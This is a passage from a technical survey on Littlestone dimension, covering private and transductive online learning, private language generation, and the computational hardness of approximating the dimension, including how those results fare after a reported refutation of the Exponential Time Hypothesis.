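To prove the lower bound, Chase and colleagues use an adversary that starts with 2^d concepts and contradicts the learner only if this leaves at least about one in 2^√d of the remaining concepts. Otherwise it announces the label that most of the remaining concepts give. They construct a sequence of instances that leaves only one concept by the end, but is short enough that the rounds without forced mistakes remove few concepts in total. Each forced mistake divides the number of remaining concepts by at most about 2^√d, so getting from 2^d concepts down to one takes on the order of √d mistakes.

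A shattered tree fixes each concept's labels only on that concept's own path. To build a class that reaches this limit, Chase and colleagues choose the other labels at random and make nearly all of them 0. A learner that predicts 0 away from the path is rarely wrong, and each label it sees there gives it a little information about which concept is correct. With enough of these labels, it can also predict most of the labels on the path. If the adversary presents the instances in an awkward order, the learner needs a pool of experts that make different guesses about which instances are on the path.

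Knowing the examples in advance can reduce mistakes much more when the dimension is infinite. For cut-offs of unlimited precision, an adaptive adversary can force a mistake in every round. But if the learner knows a million severity scores in advance, only 1,000,001 rules can be told apart on them, and the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) gives the same comparison for halfspaces, rules that separate yes from no with a flat boundary. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to T in the ordinary game but only like log T when the learner knows the examples in advance.

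Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, proved that when the learner knows the sequence of n examples in advance, the number of mistakes an adversary can force always follows one of three patterns as n grows: it equals n, is of order log n, or stays below a constant. It stays below a constant for classes with finite Littlestone dimension.

### Learning from private data

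Medical or financial records can be useful for training, but the resulting rule shouldn't reveal anyone's record. Differential privacy makes this requirement precise. Let S and S′ be two samples that differ in a single example. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent, plus δ. Theorists take δ to be tiny and often interpret it as the chance of a serious leak. Differential privacy is called pure when δ = 0 and approximate, which is weaker, when δ > 0.

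Ordinary methods can easily violate this condition. For instance, a learner that places a cut-off at the largest example with label 1 reveals that example. Adding random noise to the cut-off doesn't solve the problem if scores have unlimited precision, because all the examples may lie in an interval far narrower than the noise, and the noisy cut-off would then be useless.

A class is learnable from random samples under approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The same condition determines whether a class is learnable against an adversary, even though the examples here are random.

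Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that private learning is impossible when the dimension is infinite. Such a class contains threshold sequences of every length, so it is enough to show that long threshold sequences are hard to learn privately. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any learner that uses m examples. A combinatorial theorem of Frank Ramsey's implies that, if the sequence is long enough, it contains a large set of points on which the learner responds almost only to order. The probability that its rule labels a point 1 then depends on how many examples lie below that point, and hardly on where they are.
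2. An accurate learner must give this probability a low value at one end of the sample and a high value at the other. Somewhere in between, it jumps by an amount of order 1/m at a single example.
3. If that example moves within a wide gap between its neighbours, the jump moves with it. The learner's output distribution therefore contains information about the position of one example. Privacy limits the number of positions for which this can happen, so m must grow with the length of the sequence.

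The resulting lower bound is of order log\* d examples, where log\* d is the number of times one must take the logarithm of d before the result is at most 1. This function grows so slowly that it is only 5 for d = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. But it has no upper limit, so no finite number of examples is enough for a class of infinite dimension.

Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved the converse in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*. They first constructed a globally stable learner, meaning that it outputs one particular rule with at least some fixed probability η when given a fresh random sample.

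To get this stability, the learner runs SOA on random samples. If SOA makes all d of its possible mistakes, it has identified the correct concept, so different samples lead to the same rule. If it makes fewer, the learner runs it on two independent samples and compares the final rules. If the rules usually agree, the learner is already stable. Otherwise, it picks an instance on which they differ, guesses the label by a coin flip, and adds this example to the sample whose rule it contradicts, which forces SOA to make another mistake. After enough correct guesses, SOA reaches d mistakes and outputs the correct concept. The procedure may need up to about 2^d correct guesses, so η can be as small as roughly 1/2^(2^d).

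A stable learner is easy to make private. A private algorithm can run the learner on many separate batches of data, then use a privacy-preserving method to publish a short list of the rules it outputs often. One person's record affects only one batch, so it has little influence on which rules are common. The algorithm then uses fresh examples to choose an accurate rule from the list, again privately.

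Part of this equivalence extends to partial concepts, which leave the labels of some instances undefined. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) proves that a privately learnable class of partial concepts must have finite dimension, but leaves the converse open.

### How many private examples are enough?

The construction by Bun and colleagues needs a number of examples doubly exponential in d. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues reduced this to about d^6 in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* (2020), and Xin Lyu later reduced it to about d^5. In October 2026, Moran and Yan reduced it to order d log d, for fixed accuracy and privacy, in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*.

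Moran and Yan's method builds on the exponential mechanism, which picks a rule at random from a fixed list and strongly favours rules that fit more of the examples. One example changes each rule's score by at most one, so it barely changes the probabilities. But for an infinite class, the list has to come from the sample, so removing one example may remove a rule from the list. They give every candidate rule a rank between 0 and d and add a bonus for high rank. Each removed rule has a counterpart on the new list with a higher rank and nearly the same fit. The bonus makes the counterpart so much more likely that the removed rules have a total probability of at most about δ.

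Some classes need far fewer examples than this. A class of 2^d thresholds has dimension d, but the number of examples needed to learn it privately grows only like a power of log\* d. Several researchers therefore conjectured that any class with a small VC dimension can be learned privately from few examples, and that the number needed depends on Littlestone's dimension only through log\* d.

Stemmer and Tsfadia disproved this conjecture in November 2026 in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. They constructed classes of VC dimension 2 and Littlestone's dimension d that require on the order of d log d examples to learn privately, which matches Moran and Yan's upper bound.

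Their proof centres on a hidden chain of m = d − 2 sets of words, each containing the one before. Each example gives one set in the chain, and the learner must name any word in the largest set. Without privacy one example is enough, since every word in the given set is also in the largest. A private learner can't rely so heavily on one example. Every word in the largest set first appears at some level of the chain, and if the learner had no examples from that level, its chance of naming a word that first appears there would be at most 1/(m + 1)^4. With n examples, each level has about n/m of them, and under privacy these can raise the chance by at most a factor exponential in n/m. To have a good chance overall, the learner needs n/m to be of order log m, so n must be of order m log m. Stemmer and Tsfadia then show that an accurate private learner for their class could solve this task.

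Thresholds and these new classes can therefore have the same Littlestone dimension and almost the same VC dimension, yet require vastly different numbers of examples to learn privately.

A class can be learned privately from a finite number of examples exactly when its dimension is finite, but that number may be far too large to be useful. Every finite class has finite dimension, including the class of all labellings of a million instances. Even a learner without privacy needs on the order of a million random examples to learn that class.

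For small finite classes, the dimension may add nothing useful. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) notes that on the order of log |C| examples are always enough for private learning, often far fewer than the dimension-based bounds available at the time required. Bun and colleagues describe the equivalence as mainly of theoretical interest, because it doesn't give an efficient way to turn an online learner into a private one. Moran and Yan's bound also limits only the number of examples, not computing time.

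### Generating strings privately

The equivalence concerns learners that label examples. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (Wang and Ye, 2026) studies learners that produce examples instead. A language here is any infinite set of strings. The generator is given a class of languages and a fixed number n of distinct strings from one of them. It must, with probability 1, output infinitely many new strings from that language.

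A finite Littlestone dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, even without privacy. Consider all languages that contain every even number and any selection of odd numbers. This class has infinite dimension because the odd numbers can have any labels, but a generator can just output even numbers. Now consider a class made of pairs of languages, where the two languages in the k-th pair share exactly k strings and languages from different pairs share none. This class has dimension 2. But for any n, n examples may all be strings shared by both languages in some pair, so the generator can't determine which language to continue.

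Without privacy, the criterion is a finite closure dimension. The closure of a sample is the set of strings that belong to all the languages in the class that contain the sample. The closure dimension is the size of the largest sample whose closure is finite. Any larger sample has an infinite closure, so the generator can safely output strings from the closure that are not in the sample.

Wang and Ye prove that private generation also requires a finite nested branching dimension, which is the depth of the deepest tree of the following kind. Each node holds an infinite set that is either a language in the class or the intersection of several. The sets at a node's children are all subsets of the node's set, but only finitely many strings belong to all of them. An infinite output can therefore be correct for any one child, but not for all of them.

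A generator without privacy can handle the languages "all whole numbers from i upwards" by outputting every number above its largest example, but a private generator cannot do so with a fixed number of examples, n, if δ is small enough. Suppose one could. On a sample from the i-th language, it would have to output only numbers from i upwards. Changing at most n examples, one at a time, turns this sample into any other. Privacy limits the effect of each change, so on one fixed sample the generator must also output only numbers from i upwards, with at least some positive probability that is the same for every i. But any particular output has a smallest number, so this probability must approach zero as i grows, which is a contradiction. The nested branching dimension of this class is infinite, because each language contains infinitely many later ones and no number belongs to all of them.

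If the closure dimension is c and the nested branching dimension is b, Wang and Ye's generator needs c + 1 examples plus a number that grows roughly like b²·2^b for a fixed level of privacy. Their lower bound is the larger of c + 1 and a number of order log\* b. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide, like the one that Bun and colleagues' first bound left for private learning.

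## How hard is it to compute or approximate the dimension?

The bounds on mistakes, regret and private examples all depend on Littlestone's dimension, so applying them to a particular class requires computing or estimating the dimension. Theorists usually study this task in the explicit setting, where the algorithm receives the whole class as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each instance and a column for each concept. They measure running time in terms of n, the larger of the number of rows and the number of columns.

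Even when an algorithm can look up the label that any concept gives to any instance, the obvious algorithm for computing the dimension exactly takes quasi-polynomial time. Under several assumptions about the difficulty of other problems, no polynomial-time algorithm gives an estimate much better than a blind guess.

### An exact algorithm

Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, turn the recursion for the dimension into a test of whether Ldim(C) > d:

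1. If d = 0, answer yes if C contains at least two concepts, and no otherwise.
2. If d > 0, take each instance that some concepts in C label 0 and others label 1, split C into these two groups, and test whether both have dimension greater than d − 1.
3. Answer yes if both do for at least one instance, and no otherwise.

Each test requires at most 2|X| smaller tests, where |X| is the number of instances, and d falls by one each time. The total time is therefore at most proportional to |C| · (2|X|)^d. This bound is exponential in d, but a shattered tree of depth d needs at least 2^d concepts, so there is no need to test values of d above log2 |C|. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, n^(O(log n)), where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n.

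For a table with 1,000 instances and 1,000 concepts, the dimension is at most 9. Testing whether it is greater than 2 takes about 4 billion steps, or four seconds on a machine that runs a billion steps per second. Testing whether it is greater than 8 could take 2.6 × 10^29 steps, or about 8 trillion years.

Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Ronald Rivest observed in 1991 that the VC dimension can also be computed in quasi-polynomial time. It too never exceeds log2 |C|, so an algorithm can list all sets of up to log2 |C| instances and check whether the class shatters each one. The same table has about 2.7 × 10^21 sets of nine instances.

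Classes with a regular structure can allow much faster methods. When Daga and Ramu checked their formulas for intervals by computer, they used the general recursion only up to 16 points and relied on the structure of intervals beyond that. The hardness results don't rule out such shortcuts, because they concern algorithms that must work on every table.

### Short proofs and the class LogNP

A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Littlestone's dimension can be computed in quasi-polynomial time, so computing it is very unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, every problem in NP could be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

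This argument depends on the dimension being at most logarithmic in the size of the table. A related measure, the threshold dimension, is the length of the longest threshold sequence in the class and has no such limit. For example, the eight severity rules have Littlestone's dimension 3 but threshold dimension 7. *On the Computational Complexity of (Extended) Threshold Dimension and (Semi-)Ladder Index* (Manurangsi, 2026) proves that the threshold dimension is NP-hard to compute even from a full table.

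*On limited nondeterminism and the complexity of the V-C dimension* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1996) introduced the class LogNP for problems that seem hard but not NP-hard. Every yes answer to a LogNP problem has a proof of only about log² n bits, according to the entry *βP* in an online catalogue of complexity classes. For the VC dimension, the proof is a list of the instances in a shattered set. In a table with 1,000 rows, naming one instance takes 10 bits and naming nine takes 90. An algorithm can then quickly check whether all 512 labellings of the nine instances occur.

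Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that computing the VC dimension is LogNP-complete, meaning that it is in LogNP and every other problem in LogNP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for the VC dimension would therefore give one for every problem in LogNP. Foucaud, Gahlawat and colleagues (2025), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension*, note that LogNP lies between P (the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms) and NP, and that theorists believe it differs from both.

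In 1998 Moti Frances and Ami Litman reduced computing the VC dimension to computing Littlestone's dimension, which makes Littlestone's dimension LogNP-hard as well. Littlestone's dimension may be even harder to compute, because its natural proofs are much longer. To prove that a class has Littlestone's dimension at least 9, the natural proof is a shattered tree with 511 internal nodes, which takes about 5,000 bits to write down. The same bound on the VC dimension takes only 90 bits, enough to list a shattered set of 9 points.

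Frances and Litman's result concerns computing Littlestone's dimension exactly. Their reduction does not preserve ratios, so a good estimate of Littlestone's dimension would not necessarily give a good estimate of the VC dimension. Their result therefore left open whether an efficient algorithm could closely approximate Littlestone's dimension.

### Assumptions about 3-SAT

LogNP-hardness suggests that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it doesn't indicate how much time is needed. To estimate that, theorists turned to assumptions about 3-SAT. An input to 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses with at most three conditions each, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x5 is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments for N variables takes about 2^N steps.

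The results on Littlestone's dimension use three assumptions. In each, 2^(o(N)) means a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than N, such as 2^(√N) or 2^(N/log N).

- The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Francis Zane formulated around 2001, is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(o(N)).
- Randomised ETH extends this to algorithms that make random choices and answer correctly with probability at least 2/3.
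- Gap-ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant μ > 0, no algorithm running in time 2^(o(N)) can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates more than a fraction μ of the clauses.

Randomised ETH and Gap-ETH are both stronger assumptions than ETH. For instance, an algorithm that refutes Gap-ETH has an easier task than one that refutes ETH, because it can give any answer on formulas that are unsatisfiable but close to satisfiable. OpenAI's refutation of ETH in October 2026 therefore also refutes the other two, so results that assume any of the three no longer show that the dimension is hard to compute or approximate.

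The reductions from 3-SAT are designed to produce very large tables. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with N variables into a table of size n = 2^(√N). Then n^(log2 n) = 2^N, so for 400 variables, the table has about a million rows and n^(log2 n) is 2^400. An algorithm that computed the dimension in time n^(o(log n)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(N)), which would contradict ETH. Assuming ETH, the early LogNP results already rule out such an algorithm for computing either dimension exactly.

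### From Label Cover to mistake trees

Manurangsi and Rubinstein extended this bound to approximation. Assuming randomised ETH, they proved that for some constant ε > 0, any algorithm that approximates Littlestone's dimension to within a factor of 1 − ε takes at least n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) time. The exponent grows almost as fast as log n, so under this assumption the exact algorithm is nearly optimal even for computing a very close estimate.

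The reduction starts from a problem called Label Cover, which has variables in two groups, A and B, and a list of possible values. Each constraint links a variable in A to a variable in B, and for each value of the A variable it allows exactly one value of the B variable.

A 3-SAT formula gives a simple puzzle of this kind. Group A has one variable for each clause, and its possible values are the seven assignments to the clause's three different variables that satisfy the clause. Group B has the formula's own variables, which can be true or false. The constraints require the values in the two groups to agree.

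In this simple puzzle, the best assignment for an unsatisfiable formula may violate only one constraint, a difference too small for an estimate to detect. Manurangsi and Rubinstein therefore use a theorem of Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz that turns any formula into a puzzle of nearly the same size in which the difference is large. Some assignment meets every constraint if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise no assignment meets more than a thousandth of them.

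The next step makes the puzzle much larger by grouping its N variables into r = √N/log N blocks, with roughly the same number of constraints between every two blocks. Each block has about √N · log N variables, so it has about 2^(√N) possible assignments, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This technique is called birthday repetition because, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, two sets of about √N variables probably have a constraint between them, even if each variable appears in only a few constraints. Comparing two blocks is therefore a meaningful test of an assignment.

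The simplest version of the construction is for the VC dimension. Its concept class has two types of instance:

- Assignment elements: there is one for each block and each way of assigning values to all the variables in that block.
- Test-selection elements: there are r of these, and their labels select one of 2^r tests. Each test pairs up the blocks at random several times and examines the constraints between paired blocks.

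A concept consists of a set of blocks, a test, and values for the variables the test examines. The class includes only concepts whose values violate no constraint. A concept labels an assignment element 1 if the element's block is in the concept's set and the element agrees with the concept's values. It labels the test-selection elements with the code of its test.

If the puzzle has a solution, the class shatters a set of 2r instances, made up of the r assignment elements that match the solution, one per block, and the r test-selection elements. Any labelling of these instances selects a set of blocks and a test, and the class contains the required concept because the solution passes every test. If the puzzle is far from solvable, any assignment to a substantial share of the blocks passes only a tiny fraction of the 2^r tests. The class then shatters at most slightly more than r instances,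 about half as many as when a solution exists.

This construction fails for Littlestone's dimension because the adversary chooses the order of the instances. It can present the test-selection elements first, see which test the labels select, and then present assignment elements that pass that test. A single test involves so few variables that it is easy to pass, even in an unsolvable puzzle. The class therefore shatters a tree of depth 2r whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

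To prevent this, Manurangsi and Rubinstein make a separate set of test-selection elements for every choice of blocks. If the adversary presents one of these too early and announces the label 1, it fixes the choice of blocks and gives up most of the mistakes that the assignment elements could have caused. The concepts can still differ in their values for the tested variables, which could make up for this loss. The construction therefore includes k copies of each element, with k large enough to make the effect of these differences negligible.

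If the puzzle has a solution, the adversary presents the rk assignment elements that match it. Their labels determine a choice of blocks, and the adversary then presents the rk test-selection elements for that choice. As in the VC construction, every path has a concept that fits it, so the dimension is at least 2rk.

If the puzzle is far from solvable, the dimension is at most 1.999rk with high probability. The proof starts by assuming that the class shatters a tree deeper than this bound.

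1. Once a test-selection element has received the label 1, the remaining concepts have dimension at most 1.001rk. The first 0.997rk levels of the tree must therefore contain only assignment elements.
2. Some path through these levels gives the label 1 to assignment elements from more than 99 per cent of the blocks. These elements fix an assignment to nearly the whole puzzle.
3. Since the puzzle is far from solvable, this assignment passes very few tests, and only concepts with those tests remain.
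4. A learner can now get through the remaining instances with about 0.754rk mistakes. But the tree still has 1.002rk levels, which is a contradiction.

Most of the 0.754rk mistakes in the last step come from the test-selection elements. The code of a test has r bits, and each bit is the majority label of about k elements. When few tests remain, a single guess for the code matches about half the bits of every remaining test's code. At most half of a bit's k labels differ from the guess if the guess is right, but all k may differ if it is wrong. The learner therefore makes at most about (1/2)(k/2) + (1/2)k = 0.75k mistakes per bit on average.

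The difference between 2rk and 1.999rk is only 0.05 per cent, so the theorem rules out only extremely precise estimates of Littlestone's dimension, whereas the corresponding result for the VC dimension rules out efficient approximation even to within a factor of nearly 2. An efficient algorithm that always came within 1 per cent of the true Littlestone dimension was still possible.

### A simpler reduction from bicliques

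Five years later, Manurangsi used a much simpler reduction to rule out far rougher estimates, again under unproved assumptions. The reduction starts from a problem about networks with two kinds of node, where links run only between nodes of different kinds. A biclique is a group of nodes in which every node of one kind is linked to every node of the other. If a table has a row for each node of one kind, a column for each node of the other, and a 1 for each link, a biclique is a set of rows and columns that meet only in ones.

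The reduction needs blocks with exponentially more columns than rows. The problem is to distinguish tables that contain an all-ones block with t1 rows and 2^t1 columns from tables that don't contain one with t2 rows and 2^t2 columns, where t2 is much smaller than t1.

Manurangsi turns such a table into a concept class by leaving every 0 as it is and replacing every 1 with the result of a fair coin flip. Without the coin flips, a large all-ones block would not help the adversary, because all the concepts in it would agree.

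Suppose first that the table has a large block, say with 10 rows and 1,024 columns. After the coin flips, the block contains 1,024 random concepts on 10 instances. Any five of these instances have 32 possible labellings, and each labelling occurs 32 times on average. The chance that any of them is missing is less than one in a trillion. The class therefore almost certainly shatters the five instances, so its VC dimension and Littlestone dimension are both at least 5. In general, if t1 is at least 4, a block with t1 rows gives a dimension of at least t1/2 with probability at least 2/3.

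Now suppose that the table has no all-ones block with t2 rows and 2^t2 columns. The coin flips can't create one, since they never turn a 0 into a 1. A learner can then keep its mistakes below 2·t2 with a strategy in two stages:

- While at least 2^t2 concepts fit the labels so far, it predicts 0. Each mistake reveals an instance that all the remaining concepts label 1. After t2 such mistakes, fewer than 2^t2 concepts can remain, because otherwise they would form the forbidden block.
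- Once fewer than 2^t2 concepts remain, it predicts with the majority and makes fewer than t2 further mistakes.

For example, in the class where each concept labels one instance 1 and all others 0, every row of the table has a single 1. The table therefore has no block with one row and two columns, so t2 = 1 and the learner makes at most one mistake.

The reduction therefore preserves at least a quarter of the gap. If t1 is 40 times t2, the dimension is at least 20·t2 in the first case and less than 2·t2 in the second, so an algorithm that approximated either the VC dimension or Littlestone's dimension to within a factor of 10 could distinguish the two cases.

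Manurangsi connects bicliques to 3-SAT using an earlier reduction by Parinya Chalermsook and colleagues. For a chosen number r, the reduction turns a formula with N variables into a table whose size n is about 2^(N/√r), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If the formula is satisfiable, the table has a block for which t1 is about N/r. If every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses, the table has no all-ones block with r rows and r columns, so t2 can be r. The ratio of t1 to t2 is then about N/r².

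If r stayed fixed as N grew, this ratio would be a constant fraction of log n. But n would be exponential in N, so a polynomial-time algorithm on the table would not contradict Gap-ETH. Letting r grow, however slowly, brings n down to 2^(o(N)) and reduces the ratio by an equally slow-growing amount. So under Gap-ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Littlestone's dimension to within a factor of o(log n), meaning any factor that grows more slowly than log n, such as √(log n).

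### Planted cliques

Manurangsi also derives the o(log n) result from an assumption about random networks instead of one about 3-SAT. In a network of N nodes where each pair is linked with probability 1/2, the largest clique (a set of nodes all linked to one another) usually has only about 2 log2 N nodes. The planted clique problem is to distinguish such networks from ones where all the missing links have been added between N^δ randomly chosen nodes, for some δ between 0 and 1/2.

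With unlimited computing time, one could detect a planted clique of 42 nodes among a million, because a clique that large is unlikely to arise by chance. But *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, 2020) reports that the best algorithms known at the time took N^(O(log N)) time, where N is the number of nodes, even for planted cliques of about N^0.49 nodes, or roughly 870 in a million. One such algorithm tries every set of about log N nodes and checks whether the nodes linked to all of them form a clique.

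The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis is the conjecture that, for some δ, no algorithm running in time N^(o(log N)) gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on both types of network. It is called "strongish" because a "strong" version would also specify the constant in front of log N. The older Planted Clique Hypothesis rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

As evidence for the strongish version, Manurangsi and colleagues cite proofs that two broad families of algorithms can't do better than N^(log N). One of these, the Sum-of-Squares hierarchy, includes the best methods known for many problems with random inputs. The proofs don't rule out a faster algorithm outside these families.

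A network can be written as a table with a row and a column for each node, and a 1 wherever the two nodes are linked or identical. A planted clique gives an all-ones block with N^δ rows and N^δ columns, while a random network almost certainly has no all-ones block with more than about 6 log2 N of each. But t1 is the logarithm of the number of columns in the block, so for the planted clique it is δ log2 N, which is less than the 6 log2 N for random networks.

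Manurangsi corrects this by replacing the columns with all lists of ℓ columns. A list has a 1 in a row only if all ℓ of its columns do. The planted block now has N^(δℓ) columns, so t1 rises to δℓ log2 N, while t2 remains about 6 log2 N. With δ = 0.4 and ℓ = 600, the ratio is 40. A large enough constant ℓ rules out approximation within any given constant factor. To get close to a factor of log n, Manurangsi instead takes random lists of both rows and columns.

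The table below lists the results for Littlestone's dimension. The first row is from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's 2017 paper, and the others are from Manurangsi's. The reductions use coin flips, so the assumptions must also cover randomised algorithms.

| Assumption | Approximation factor ruled out | For algorithms running in time |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised ETH | 1 − ε, for some small constant ε | less than n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) |
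| ETH | o(log n/(log log n)^ξ), for some constant ξ | polynomial |
| Gap-ETH | o(log n) | polynomial |
| Gap-ETH | any constant | n^(o((log n)^(1/3))) |
| Planted Clique Hypothesis | any constant | polynomial |
| Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis | o(log n) | polynomial |
| Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis | any constant | n^(o(log n)) |

The last row means that, if the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis is true, even estimating the dimension within a factor of 100 takes almost as long as computing it exactly, since both need time n to the power of some constant times log n. The time bound under Gap-ETH is weaker because the best lower bounds that ETH and Gap-ETH give for finding a biclique with k nodes on each side have only √k in the exponent, while the obvious method takes time about n^k.

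### Why a logarithmic factor is the limit

A factor of log n is trivial to achieve. The dimension of any class C with at least two concepts lies between 1 and log2 |C|, so an algorithm that always outputs 1 is within a factor of log2 |C|. It also never overestimates, as Manurangsi's definition of approximation requires. The hardness result is therefore tight. If the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this factor by more than a constant factor.

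The approximation can be improved by a constant factor. For the class with 1,000 instances and 1,000 concepts, the answer 1 could be too low by a factor of 9. The four-second test of whether the dimension is greater than 2 reduces this to a factor of 3. If the dimension is greater than 2, it is between 3 and 9, and the algorithm outputs 3. Otherwise, a quicker test finds the exact value. In general, testing whether the dimension is at least a fixed number c takes time of order n^c and gives an approximation factor of (log2 |C|)/c. Raising c by 1 improves the estimate but multiplies the running time by about n.

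An algorithm would be much better if its exponent of n stayed the same for every c. One that took time 2^(2^c) · n^3, for example, would be practical for classes of very small dimension. Rodney Downey, Patricia Evans and Michael Fellows gave evidence in 1993 that no such algorithm computes the VC dimension exactly. Manurangsi shows that, under Gap-ETH or the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis, no such algorithm can even distinguish dimension at least c from dimension below c/α, where α is any factor that grows more slowly than c. This holds for both the VC dimension and Littlestone's dimension.

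The algorithm may receive a circuit that computes each label instead of a full table of labels. The class can then be exponentially larger than its description, and computing Littlestone's dimension becomes PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

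## Does the hardness survive the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis?

Most of the hardness survives, but under different assumptions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which many of the lower bounds for estimating Littlestone's dimension assumed. Petr Spelda and Vit Stritecky had relied on such bounds in a 2025 argument that the alignment of language models can be unpredictable. The reductions from 3-SAT are still correct, and an older conjecture about satisfiability can replace ETH with slightly weaker results. The refutation also doesn't give a faster algorithm for the dimension itself, because the reductions turn formulas into tables, not the reverse.

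### The new algorithms

Both algorithms take time 2^(O(N log log N/√(log N))) on 3-SAT formulas with N variables. The exponent grows more slowly than N, which contradicts ETH. They also count the satisfying assignments and work for any fixed limit on the number of literals per clause.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 and no clause linked the groups, one could count the solutions for each group separately and multiply, which takes 2 × 2^50 steps instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm places the formula in a family of related problems, one for each value of a number T. T = 0 gives the original problem, and at certain other values the problem nearly splits into small groups. The total is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can compute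 it at those values and work back to T = 0.

For example, the clauses "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3" have five satisfying assignments, but they don't split because they share x2. If we replace x2 in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)·x2 + T·x3, the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on x3, so the problem splits into parts with three solutions and one solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. That value and the slope of −2 give the answer 5 at T = 0. Larger formulas need several values of T and higher derivatives, and the running time comes from balancing this extra computation against the size of the groups. This version has a slightly larger exponent than the best bound, which OpenAI proves by a different method.

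The same algorithms refute randomised ETH and Gap-ETH, which are stronger assumptions. They refute Gap-ETH because an algorithm that decides satisfiability also separates satisfiable formulas from those far from satisfiable.

The guaranteed speed-up appears only for extremely large formulas. Dias and Lima extracted the constants from OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement on exhaustive search only if the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. ETH is still refuted, because it is a conjecture about how running time grows as formulas get larger without limit. The hardness results are also remote from practice. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's reduction turns every satisfiable formula into a class of dimension at least 20 billion, so the table has at least 2^(20 billion) columns.

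### An older and weaker conjecture

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) in 1990, about a decade before ETH. SH is the conjecture that, for every fixed ε > 0, no algorithm decides satisfiability in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))) for formulas of length L whose clauses may have any number of conditions.

SH is still open, because refuting it would take an algorithm that divides the exponent by a fixed power of the formula's length, N. The new algorithms divide it by only about √(log N)/log log N. For N = 2^10,000, ignoring constants, that is a factor of 7.5, while even N^0.01 is about 10^30.

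Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, publishing as the MIT Hardness Group, prove in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that SH is equivalent to a conjecture that theorists proposed after the refutation under the names Weak ETH and Almost-ETH. Under this conjecture, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with N variables in time O(2^(N^(1−ε))) for any fixed ε > 0.

The main difficulty in the proof is that a formula with N variables may have about N³ clauses, so its length can be much greater than N. Brunner and colleagues use sparsification, which replaces the formula with 2^(O(N^(1−δ))) formulas of only O(N^(1+Cδ)) clauses each, where C is a constant and δ can be any small positive number. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new ones is. If an algorithm saved a fixed power in terms of length, one could choose δ so small that running it on all the new formulas still saved a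 fixed power in terms of N.

SH also makes a separate gap assumption unnecessary. A theorem of Irit Dinur turns a formula with s variables and clauses in total into one that is larger by a factor of at most a power of log s. The new formula is satisfiable if the old one is, and otherwise every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of its clauses. Under ETH, this increase in size weakened the resulting bounds, which is why theorists also used Gap-ETH. Under SH it makes no difference, because the factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of s.

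### Carrying lower bounds over

Brunner and colleagues give a general rule for replacing ETH with SH. Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem, in time at most 2^(O(s^α)) for a constant α < 1. Suppose also that some measure K of that instance is at most s^(b+o(1)) for a constant b. Then, if SH is true, no algorithm solves the other problem in time 2^(O(K^(1/b−ε))) for any constant ε > 0, even with an extra factor polynomial in the length of the instance. Together with the reduction, such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s^(1−c))) for some c > 0.

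For instance, one classic reduction turns 3-SAT into a version in which the links between variables and clauses can be drawn on paper without crossing. The reduction squares the size of the formula, so b = 2. Let K be the number of variables in the new version. ETH would have ruled out time 2^(o(√K)) for it, and SH rules out 2^(O(K^(1/2−ε))).

SH does not rule out speedups by logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm for Littlestone's dimension that took time n^(log n/log log n) on tables of size n would have contradicted ETH but would not contradict SH.

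### Very precise estimates

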